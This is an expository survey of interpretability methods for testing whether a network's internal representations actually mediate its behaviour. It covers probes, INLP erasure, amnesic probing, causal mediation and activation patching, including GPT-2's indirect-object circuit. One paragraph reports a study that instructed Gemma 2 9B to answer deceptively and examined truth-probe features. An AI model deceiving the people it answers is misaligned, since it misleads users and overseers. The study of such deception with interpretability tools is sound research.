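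The guarantee covers the concept layer as a whole, which is trivially a mediator, like any other complete layer. Individual concepts within it may still have no influence on the output. Rountree and colleagues describe a bird classifier that labels every cardinal "has red plumage", although its prediction depends on "has crest". Both concepts are in the layer and are present whenever the network predicts a cardinal, but only "has crest" affects the prediction.

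Rountree and colleagues therefore add three conditions to the training objective. Necessity requires that giving an absent concept the vector it would have if it were present should leave the output unchanged. Sufficiency requires that the separate contributions of the concepts that are present should add up to the correct output. Independence requires that the effect of all the concepts together should equal the sum of their separate effects. An optional fourth condition prevents a few of the concepts that are present from accounting for the whole output. They applied the method to flying a simulated aircraft behind another, driving a simulated car and identifying 200 species of bird, using between 3 and 112 concepts.

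Even when training achieves all this, a concept's name may not describe everything its vector carries. The vector's length indicates whether the concept is present, but its direction can vary with how the concept appears in a particular case, and nothing in the architecture limits what the direction can encode. Two situations can therefore both count as "climb" and lead to different commands for the aircraft. Because the input is screened off by the full vector rather than the label, someone who knows only the label "climb" may still learn something about the output from the input. The guarantee also applies only to the new network, which learns the same task as the original but need not do it in the same way.

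## The removal criterion: the behaviour fails without the representation

The unit h1 in the three-unit example meets the screening-off criterion because the output can be read perfectly from h1, even though h1 has no influence on the output. The removal criterion excludes such cases because it counts a representation as mediating a behaviour only if removing the representation impairs the behaviour.

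The best argument for the removal criterion is that it tests the part of the network that a probe doesn't, the layers after the one being probed. A probe's accuracy depends only on the activations it reads, so it would stay the same if all the later layers had random weights. If those layers rely on a property, removing it should make the network perform worse. If performance doesn't change, the property can't have mattered much. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) based a test for language models on these two inferences in *Amnesic Probing*.

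### Readable information with little effect on the output

Several studies from 2026 found information that is easy to read from a network but has little effect on the network's behaviour. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to take a number N, a base B and a position D, and give the digit at that position when N is written in base B. The obvious method is to compute B^D, divide N by it, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by B. The models answered 99.83% of new questions correctly, and linear probes found the intermediate results of this method in plausible places. At the token for D, a probe recovered the quotient N/B^D with an R² of 0.96, where 1 would be perfect.

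Darade and Thorat then blocked attention from the output positions to the token for D. Probes decoded the quotient best at that token around layer 2, but blocking layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%. Accuracy fell to 35% only when they blocked layers 1 to 9. Attention in the early layers seems to carry D itself. When they replaced its signal with the one from a different prompt, the answer changed if the prompts differed in D but not if they differed only in N or only in B. The quotient depends on all three numbers, so the output positions can't have been getting it from that token. The probes could also recover much of the same information from untrained networks, in some cases nearly as well as after training.

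Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap inside a truth probe. They told the language model Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and broke its activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by how well each aligned with the probe's direction, then by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 2 of the top 16 features were on both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing equally many that ranked high only for alignment with the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

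The features were chosen because the answer is sensitive to them, so it isn't surprising that removing them matters. The small effect of removing the probe's other features is more informative. The gap was also smaller, at 12% against 8.5%, when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other.

Other researchers have tested whether a model uses a representation by steering, which means adding a direction to the activation instead of removing one. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for directions that encode which category something belongs to. They would then subtract "part of France" from the activation for Paris, add "part of Germany", and check whether the model preferred Germany. For organisms, their directions identified the right category in Qwen3 14B 80%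 of the time but steered the answer successfully 12% of the time. In Llama 3.2 3B the figures were 90% and 65%.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that distinguishes realized (final) gains and losses from ones that are still open, a difference that affects how much risk people take. Steering along it left the model's median wager unchanged at every strength. But when they asked the model which kind of outcome a prompt described, steering with a closely related direction raised the share of "realized" answers only from 14% to 20%. The direction may therefore be a poor way to change what the model represents. Removal can support a stronger conclusion than failed steering, which shows only that one intervention had no effect, provided that it really removes the information.

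### Ablating one direction

The simplest kind of removal takes out the direction that a linear probe has found. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, one replaces the activation h with

h′ = h − (h · w)w.

After the ablation, the activation has no component along the original probe's weight vector w, so that probe gives the same output for every input. The experimenter then runs the rest of the network and compares its performance with and without the ablation. Removing random directions provides a baseline.

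Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, applied this test to a 27-million-parameter network that solves Sudoku puzzles by repeatedly updating an internal state. Linear probes predicted with about 88% accuracy whether a cell broke the rule for its row, column or box. Removing the probes' directions reduced performance no more than removing random ones, although setting one of the network's two internal states to zero at every step lowered the share of correct cells by 19 points. They concluded that the network doesn't depend causally on the directions the probes found.

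If the behaviour survives ablating one direction, the network may still need the information, because many other directions may reveal the same property and remain intact.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed a method for removing all of these directions. They wanted to stop classifiers from using a person's gender or race, for example when screening job applicants. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

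1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, which consists of the directions that make no difference to its scores.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common answer.

Each round removes one dimension if the property has two values, and up to one per value if it has more. The rounds combine into a single projection that applies to any new activation.

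Ravfogel and colleagues tried the method on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. At first, a linear classifier could perfectly distinguish words with male associations from words with female ones. After 35 rounds, its accuracy fell to 49.3%, about chance. A small neural network trained on the resulting vectors was still 85% accurate, because the method removes only information that a linear classifier can use.

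### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues used erasure to test whether BERT uses a property to predict words. They removed the property from BERT's activations with INLP and measured how much worse its predictions became. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions instead. In a second control, they gave the model back the correct value of the property and retrained the layers that follow the erasure. If the model recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

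The table gives their results for BERT's last layer. The original accuracy is so high because the input includes the word to be predicted. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy before | After random removal | After erasure | After restoring the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
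| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |

Coarse part of speech is the clearest positive case. Erasing it lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing as many random directions lowered it by less than 5. Phrase boundaries are the clearest negative case, because probes read them well but erasing them slightly improved the predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may already have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the word to be predicted and erased the boundaries one layer at a time, erasing them in the middle layers did affect the predictions. A null result at one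 layer therefore doesn't show that the network never uses the property.

Probe accuracy showed no correlation with the effect of erasure across the six properties. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that a probe can read a property whose erasure has no measurable effect.

With the target word hidden, erasing coarse part of speech reduced accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences the model replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say", as one would expect if it had lost the information about which kind of word belonged in the gap.

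### Refitting the probe

Many researchers still ablate only one direction. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, asked whether this removes the information at all, and checked by training a new probe on the ablated activations. The experiments used three tasks in which a network has to keep track of something as it reads a sequence:

- Parity: whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
- Permutations: which of six possible orders three objects are in after a series of swaps and rotations.
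- Brackets: how deeply nested the current position is in a sequence with two types of bracket.

Jiang trained five kinds of four-layer network, each four times per task. The five were a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which passes a running state from token to token instead of using attention), and two older recurrent designs, the LSTM and the GRU. Jiang also fine-tuned larger pretrained models, including the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M.

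The new probes did as well as the old ones. On the bracket task, a probe on the transformer's first layer had an accuracy of 1.000 before and after the ablation. On parity, the accuracy of a probe on Mamba's last layer went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of 60 trained networks, accuracy after removing one direction stayed within 0.02 of its original value.

Jiang explains this with an activation of two numbers, h = (y, y), in which the network stores the same binary property y twice. Suppose the probe reads the first number. Ablating its direction gives h′ = (0, y), so the old probe can no longer read y, but a new one can read it from the second number. If the rest of the network reads the first number, the task fails even though y is still present. If it reads the second, the task is unaffected, however much it depends on y. Neither result shows whether the network needs y. The outcome also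 depends on which probe was trained, because ablating the direction of a probe that weights both numbers equally would remove both copies.

Jiang found that on the bracket task, ablating one direction reduced networks' accuracy by close to a third, even though a new probe could decode the nesting depth perfectly. On parity and permutations, it reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, which one might have taken as evidence that the networks didn't use the information.

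Jiang then replaced the single ablation with INLP, removing up to 100 of the 128 dimensions in the small networks and up to 256 of 768 in Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. The loss is measured relative to chance:

loss = (original accuracy − accuracy after erasure) / (original accuracy − chance).

A loss of 0 means no effect and a loss of 1 means that the network is guessing. On parity, removing the representation's subspace produced a loss of 0.71 in Pythia-160M and 0.89 in Mamba-130M, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces of equal size. Both networks therefore relied on these representations for most of their performance, although the representations had seemed irrelevant when ablating one direction produced losses of at most 0.036 and 0.002 at any layer. In nine of the ten combinations of small network and task for parity and permutations, the loss was between 0.78 and 0.98, compared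 with at most 0.04 for random subspaces.

The reversal is convincing as a criticism of single-direction ablation, but the erasure was often incomplete. Only 4 of 16 runs with the pretrained models reached the point where no linear probe beat chance. In the small LSTM on parity, a new probe still scored 0.86 after 100 directions were removed, although the network had lost 0.97 of its advantage over guessing. By Jiang's own argument, this loss shows that the network depended on the form in which it had stored parity, since parity itself was still readable. The results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity. An appendix reports single-direction losses of 19% and 32% for a small Mamba and a small transformer on parity, much larger than the figures in the main text, so the contrast may be smaller than it first appears.

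One run of the small Mamba gave the opposite result. INLP brought the parity probe down to chance by removing only 23 directions, but the network still solved the task as well as before. It may have been using parity in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

Jiang also found that the layer where a probe reads a property best may not be the one where ablation does the most harm. On the bracket task, the probe on Mamba-130M was most accurate at the last layer, at 99%. Ablating the probe's direction there reduced performance by 0.7%, compared with 46% four layers earlier.

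Given these findings, the information about broken rules may have survived the ablation in the Sudoku network. Rodrigues and Kang's result shows that the network doesn't depend on the particular directions their probes found. Testing whether it depends on the information would require a fuller erasure and a new probe to confirm that the erasure had worked.

### Removal in the three-unit example

The hidden units in the three-unit example are (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x), and the output is y = 2·h2 + h3. Setting h3 to zero makes the output 0 for both inputs, so it no longer depends on x. Setting h1 to zero leaves the output equal to x, and setting h2 to zero changes nothing because h2 is already zero. Only h3 therefore meets the removal criterion, whereas h1, an unused copy of x, met the screening-off criterion.

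But with h3 deleted, a new probe can still read x perfectly from h1, so the experiment shows that the output depends on h3, but not what would happen if x were missing from the whole layer. The refit check matters even more if the first probe read h1. Ablating that probe's direction would leave the output intact, and one might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use x. A new probe would still read x from h3, which would reveal the mistake.

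Erasing x completely means deleting both h1 and h3. The output is then 0 and no probe can recover x, so the network needs x at this layer, but this experiment alone can't show which of the two units passed x on. Researchers need complete erasure to claim that the network needs a property. To test whether one particular representation carries the property, they need to remove that representation and leave the other copies alone. Jiang's criticism applies to researchers who remove only one representation and then draw a conclusion about whether the network needs the property. If removing that representation does far more damage than comparable random removals, the result is still good evidence about that representation.

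### Nonlinear traces, collateral damage and correlated properties

Even a careful erasure can mislead. The behaviour may survive because the network uses traces of the property that the probes missed, or because another component has taken over. It may fail because the erasure destroyed something else it depends on.

Nonlinear traces are a problem because the rest of the network is nonlinear and may be able to use information that a linear probe can't detect. Elazar and colleagues saw signs of this in BERT when they erased coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers and probes on later layers recovered it with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. The natural control is to refit both a linear and a nonlinear probe after the erasure. Jiang found that small neural network probes decoded parity and nesting depth hardly better than linear probes at the most important layers,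 but this comparison used intact activations, so it doesn't show what a nonlinear probe could decode after the erasure.

Erasure can also use nonlinear probes. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a method that trains a neural network to predict the property, then uses its gradients to choose the direction in which to move each activation. This extends erasure to more kinds of trace, but Jiang notes that in earlier work, protection against one nonlinear probe didn't carry over to another. If an activation identifies the input, a complicated enough function can compute every property of the input from it, so hiding a property from all functions would mean removing almost everything. Erasure is therefore always relative to a class of probes, and a null result is only as strong as that class.

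Collateral damage is the more serious problem when the behaviour fails. INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations to erase grammatical relations, so it would be surprising if word prediction had survived. Removing random subspaces of the same size shows how much damage comes from the amount removed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment and found that random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties tested. Erasing grammatical relations reduced accuracy to 8.7%, but removing as many random directions reduced it to 4.7%, so the drop is not evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

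They then tried two methods that remove far less. Mean projection removes one direction per class, from the average activation of all the other classes to the average activation of that class. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had reported that a single such projection hides gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbs the remaining space less. The other method, LEACE, provably removes all linear information about the property. With 41 directions instead of 779, mean projection lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5% and LEACE lowered it to 86.8%, while the random removals lowered it by less than half a point. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but most of the damage in the original experiment came from the removal method.

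Random directions can also be too easy a comparison, because removing a direction along which a network's activations barely vary does little whether or not the network uses it. Jiang therefore also chose random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe's, to within 20%. Removing one of these never lowered performance by more than 0.4%, so the amount of variation doesn't explain the damage from removing the probe's direction. Comparing variation can also reveal when a null result is uninformative. In Mamba-130M on parity, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, so the tiny loss from removing it doesn't show whether the model uses it.

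None of these random controls shows whether erasing one property also removed a correlated one, because random directions have no special connection to either. A word's grammatical role is related to its position in the sentence, so a probe for the role may partly detect position, and erasing what it finds will remove some of both. Elazar and colleagues' control, which restores the correct labels, is more relevant. If the erasure also removed information about position, restoring the grammatical role shouldn't fully repair the damage. For grammatical relations, accuracy returned only to 73.8%, which suggests that the erasure had removed something else as well.

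Full recovery is harder to interpret, because the retrained layers may learn to solve the task in a new way. For four of the six properties, accuracy rose above its original level, so the labels and the retraining must themselves have improved accuracy.

A more direct test for the problem is Harding's requirement, from the first section, that probes for other properties should give the same outputs before and after the erasure. One can also keep the correlated property constant while training the probes. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly trained each round's probe on people from a single profession when they erased gender from a profession classifier. They did this to hide gender within each profession, but it also keeps a probe from using profession to predict gender. The approach needs examples in which one property varies while the other stays the same. If the two always occur together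 in the data, any erasure that hides one from the probes also hides the other.

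## The share-of-effect criterion: how much of the input's influence passes through a component

The share-of-effect criterion measures how much a representation mediates, not just whether it does. A researcher takes two inputs that lead to different outputs and runs the network on the first, but sets one component to the value it has on the second. If the output moves a third of the way towards the second input's output, a third of the effect passes through that component. This intervention is gentler than erasing a property, which usually changes the activations far more than a change of input would.

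### Total, direct and indirect effects

The measurement comes from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians developed to separate the routes by which a treatment affects an outcome. In one of Judea Pearl's examples, a drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug affects the disease both directly and indirectly through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied the method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treating neurons and attention heads (the parallel units that make up a transformer's attention mechanism) as mediators.

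Let Y(x) be the output on input x, and M(x) the value of the candidate mediator on that input. Let Y(x, m) be the output when the network runs on x but the experimenter sets the mediator to m. For a change of input from x to x′, the effects are:

- Total effect: TE = Y(x′) − Y(x)
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x)
- Natural direct effect: NDE = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x)

"Natural" means the mediator takes a value one of the two inputs would give it, rather than a constant the experimenter picks. The mediator's share is the natural indirect effect (NIE) divided by the total effect (TE).

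In medicine, nobody can observe how a patient who took the drug would have fared with the amount of aspirin she would have taken without it. Researchers have to estimate this from other patients, using assumptions. In a neural network, one can measure the indirect effect directly with activation patching, by patching the component's activation from a run on x′ into a run on x and subtracting the output of an ordinary run on x from the patched run's output.

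Vig and colleagues used this criterion to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man", measured as the proportional change in the ratio, was therefore about 93. They then patched neurons and attention heads to measure how much of such effects each one carried. A small number of components carried most of the effect. The direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total, which surprised them because the network is nonlinear.

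### The effects in the three-unit example

In the three-unit network, the hidden units are (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x) and the output is y = 2·h2 + h3. Changing the input from −1 to +1 changes the output from −1 to +1, so the total effect is 2.

To find the indirect effect through h3, we run the network on −1, which gives hidden units (−1, 0, −1), and set h3 to +1. The output rises from −1 to +1, so the indirect effect is 2. To find the direct effect, we run the network on +1 and hold h3 at −1. The output is −1, the same as on input −1, so the direct effect is 0.

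| Mediator | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| h2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| h3 | 2 | 0 | 100% |

The criterion picks out h3, as removal did, and also measures how much of the input's effect passes through each unit. Suppose the output were 0.25·h1 + 0.75·h3 instead. Both units would screen off the input, and removing either would change the output. The shares, 25% and 75%, would show that h3 carries three times as much of the effect as h1.

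The dormant unit h2 has no share of the effect, although it has the largest weight in the network. Patching a whole unit uses only values that the unit takes on real inputs, and h2 is zero on both inputs. Patching a learned subspace can give units values that they don't take on either input.

### Choosing the unit and the replacement value

A whole layer of a feedforward network always has a share of 100%, so a share is informative only if the unit is small enough. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, survey the units researchers use. They want a unit to cover as little of the network as possible, work across a wide range of inputs, affect only the behaviour in question, and be faithful to the original network. No unit does well on all four criteria.

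| Unit | Number | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Dozens | Easy to test every one | Mixes everything the network is computing |
| Attention head | Hundreds or thousands | Shows how information moves between tokens | Usually has several functions |
| Neuron | Thousands or more | The smallest part of the network itself | Often responds to unrelated things |
| Direction or subspace | Infinite | Can match a concept spread over many neurons | One has to train something to find it |

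The best unit depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues think layers, heads or neurons may be enough for someone who only wants to know where in the network to make an edit. They recommend searching for a subspace of several dimensions to test a specific hypothesis about how the network solves a task. Someone with no hypothesis could start with the single directions that a sparse autoencoder finds. A search that requires more training is more likely to find a concept the network doesn't have.

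Testing every head or neuron takes at least one run per unit. A faster approximation estimates every unit's effect with a single backward pass. It multiplies the slope of the output with respect to each activation by the difference between the activation's two values, and it is accurate only where the network is close to linear.

The result also depends on the replacement value. Suppose we are studying how a model chooses between "is" and "are" after "The key". Replacing a component's value with its value on "The keys" isolates components that respond to grammatical number. Setting the component to zero or to its average value also removes any other information it carries. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Ablating it might make "is" less likely after "dog", but this would reveal nothing general about how the model matches verbs to subjects.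 A paired input measures a component's share of the difference between two particular inputs, so it can't reveal a component that has the same value on both, even if the task depends on it.

### Two components that do the same work

The shares in the three-unit network add up to 100% because its output is a weighted sum. They need not add up in general. Suppose that x is 0 or 1, that two units m1 and m2 both copy it, and that the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

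y = OR(m1, m2).

Changing x from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 1, and all of it passes through the two units together. We can measure the contribution of m1 alone in two ways. If we run the network on x = 1 and patch m1 from 1 to 0, the output stays at 1 because m2 is still 1, so the measured effect is 0. If we run it on x = 0 and patch m1 from 0 to 1, the output changes from 0 to 1, so the measured effect is 1. The same is true of m2. The separate effects add up to 0 if we patch downwards and 2 if we patch upwards, although the total effect is 1.

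Interpretability researchers call the input on which the network does its task the clean input, and the altered one the corrupted input. Noising puts a corrupted value into the clean run, and denoising puts a clean value into the corrupted run. With x = 1 as the clean input, noising the units of an OR one at a time detects neither, while denoising them one at a time detects both. Heimersheim and Nanda point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that the pattern reverses for AND, where the output is 1 only if both units are 1. Corrupting either unit changes the output, but restoring only one leaves it unchanged.

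| Output | Each noising effect | Sum | Each denoising effect | Sum | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR(m1, m2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AND(m1, m2) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes combining the two procedures, which finds the units of both gates but fails for some other functions. Suppose three units copy x and the output is their majority value. Corrupting one unit leaves two correct ones, so noising has no effect. When all three are corrupted, restoring one leaves two incorrect ones, so denoising has no effect either. Each unit has a share of zero by both measures, although the three together carry the whole effect.

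Philosophers of causation call this problem overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes that would each have been enough. Aaron Mueller, the survey's first author, argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) that overdetermination makes researchers systematically miss redundant causes. Engineers can often delete many of a trained network's weights with little loss of performance, which shows that redundancy is common. Mueller also discusses preemption, in which a backup cause takes effect only if the main one is absent. Noising one component at a time can then miss both causes, because the backup preserves the effect when the main cause is noised, and noising the backup changes nothing while the main cause is intact. The best-known example of preemption is in GPT-2.

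### The circuit for indirect objects

A circuit is a part of a network that is responsible for some behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before the scores are converted into probabilities. Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

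The rule for solving the task is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together carry out most of this:

- Three duplicate token heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has already occurred.
- Four induction heads detect the same thing by another route. They rely on two previous token heads, which copy information about the first "John" to the word after it.
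- Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pass the result to the end of the sentence, where it makes the next group pay less attention to "John".
- Three name mover heads attend to the remaining name and raise its score in the output.
- Two negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.
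- Eight backup name mover heads take over if the name movers stop working.

To find the name movers, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its value on a sentence that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This lowered the logit difference much more for three heads than for the others. These heads attended to the correct name with an average weight of 0.59, and a separate test confirmed that they copy whatever name they attend to.

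Wang and colleagues found the backups only by knocking out the name movers and checking which other heads then mattered. They labelled a head as a backup if it was outside the other groups and its effect now exceeded 2%, a threshold they called arbitrary. Eight heads qualified. The model's MLPs, the small networks that follow attention in each layer, showed a similar pattern. Knocking out any one of them after the first layer did little harm, so testing them one at a time would have suggested that none of these mattered, but knocking out all of them made the task impossible.

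### The interaction term

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out exactly how noising and denoising differ. Their argument begins with the residual stream, to which every component of a transformer adds its result. When a researcher patches one component, everything else in the stream passes around it. Call the component's contribution m and the contribution of everything else b, the bypass. The later layers compute the output from the sum, so the output is Ψ(b + m) for some function Ψ. Let m and b be the values on the corrupted input, and m′ and b′ the values on the clean one. Then:

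- Denoising effect = Ψ(b + m′) − Ψ(b + m)
- Noising effect = Ψ(b′ + m′) − Ψ(b′ + m)

Both measure what happens when the component changes from m to m′. Denoising does so while the rest of the network processes the corrupted input, and noising while it processes the clean one. The difference between them is the interaction:

INT = Ψ(b′ + m′) − Ψ(b′ + m) − Ψ(b + m′) + Ψ(b + m).

The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of everything else. For either unit of the OR it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and for either unit of the AND it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. The total effect has three parts:

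TE = denoising effect + direct effect + INT.

For a unit of the OR, this is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The denoising effect is the natural indirect effect as defined above, which Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect. They use "natural indirect effect" for the noising effect, which includes the interaction. They note that noising is the more common way to measure a component's importance, so most published scores include an interaction, even if no one measured it.

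They also proved how the interaction scales. If Ψ is smooth, then

INT = (m′ − m)ᵀ H (b′ − b),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the region between the four states. In other words, the interaction depends on how far the component moves, how far the bypass moves, and how curved the later computation is along those two directions. With a single dimension and Ψ(z) = z², for instance, the interaction is 2(m′ − m)(b′ − b). If the two inputs become more alike, so that both differences halve, the interaction falls to a quarter of its size. The component's own effect typically falls only to about half, so for similar inputs the interaction matters less.

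The interaction vanishes if either the component or the bypass has the same value on both inputs. It also vanishes if their effects add up, as they do when the later computation is linear, which is why the shares in the three-unit network summed to one. Whether effects add up also depends on the scale used to measure the output. If two components each double the odds of a word, their effects interact on the odds scale but add up on the log-odds scale.

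Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by their noising and denoising effects on several tasks. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.99 for subject–verb agreement, where the clean and corrupted prompts differ in one word, but only 0.51 for indirect objects with three random names. They think the similarity between clean and corrupted prompts also explains why the effects in Vig and colleagues' study of gender bias were nearly additive.

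### Interactions in GPT-2's circuit

The table shows results for some of the heads in the circuit, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9. The effects are in units of logit difference, and the ranks are out of all 144 heads.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
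| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 0.82 (3) | 0.38 (10) | −0.44 |
| L10H10 | Backup | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.00 (63) | 0.54 (5) | 0.54 |
| L10H7 | Negative | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | 0.37 |

The name movers behave like the units of an OR. The corrupted prompts mention neither Mary nor John, so the total effect should be close to the model's usual logit difference of 3.56. L9H9's share is then about 72% by denoising and 8% by noising. The three name movers' denoising effects add up to 4.48, which is more than the total, while their noising effects add up to 0.20. L9H6 ranks second among all the model's heads by denoising and third from last by noising.

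The heads that detect the repeated name behave like inputs to an AND gate. Noising L5H5 lowers the logit difference by more than 1, but denoising it does almost nothing. Denoising restores the signal that a name occurred twice, but the rest of the model is still processing three unrelated names, so there is no "Mary" for the name movers to copy.

So two correct measurements of what share of the effect passes through L9H9 or L5H5 can give nearly opposite answers. Even if we counted only one of these measurements as mediation, neither choice would recover the known circuit.

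### Why the interaction is hard to avoid

Ranking components by their denoising effects, which contain no interaction, finds more of the backup heads than ranking by noising, but misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Seven of the eight backup heads are among the top 26 heads by denoising, compared with four by noising. Of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, only L5H5 is in the top 26 by denoising.

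Another remedy is to make the two prompts as similar as possible, so that the interaction becomes small. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues only swapped the names in the original sentence, the correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.51 to 0.92. The heads that detect repetition then received low scores from noising as well. Both prompts contain a repeated name, so the comparison can't show that the model needs to detect one, and the measurements agree because they test less of the mechanism.

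One can also patch several components together. Patching both units of the OR gives the correct effect of 1 in either direction. The interaction disappears when a group includes every route to the output. But it is hard to know which components to group, because GPT-2 small's 144 heads alone form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible groups, and larger models have many more. Wang and colleagues found the backups because they already understood the name movers well enough to knock them out together.

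The problem may not show up in small artificial networks. Some benchmarks for interpretability methods use transformers that the program Tracr compiles from hand-written code, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that interactions in these transformers were very small. A method can therefore do well on such a benchmark without being able to handle interactions.

### The interaction as a diagnostic

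Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend measuring the interaction and interpreting it, as epidemiologists already do. In one study of the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, alcohol seemed to promote infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones, a difference that a single average effect would have hidden.

In GPT-2's circuit, the size and sign of a head's interaction give some indication of what the head does. A negative interaction suggests other heads do the same work, as with the name movers and most of the backups. A positive interaction with a denoising effect near zero suggests the head depends on others being active, as with the heads that detect the repeated name. A large interaction of either sign suggests that the head's score would change with the choice of prompts or the direction of patching.

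The interpretation is less reliable than the warning. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested which heads compensate for the name movers by patching all three name movers and measuring how much each backup's effect increased. L10H10 has the most negative interaction of the eight backups, but its effect hardly changed. L11H2 has an interaction very close to zero, yet its effect rose by 0.60, from −0.36 to +0.24, so it went from harming the model's performance to helping it. You therefore can't tell from the sign of a head's own interaction which heads it can replace. The interaction can also miss redundancy altogether, as in the majority example, where each of the three units has an interaction of zero.

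Measuring interactions between particular components avoids this problem. The cross-interaction of two components is the effect of noising both minus the sum of the effects of noising each alone. It is positive if each component matters more when the other is noised, and negative if one relies on the other's output, because noising the earlier component already disrupts the later one's input. The cross-interaction was negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that helps detect the repeated name, as expected if the S-inhibition heads use the other heads' output.

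The same measurement revealed redundancy in a circuit where nobody had looked for it. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small favours endings above 32. Earlier work had described its first few MLPs as mostly a chain, with each relying on the ones before it. Noising the second MLP lowered the model's preference for correct endings by 0.37, and noising the third lowered it by 0.52. Noising both lowered it by 1.11, which is 0.22 more than the sum of the separate effects, so the two MLPs' functions partly overlap.

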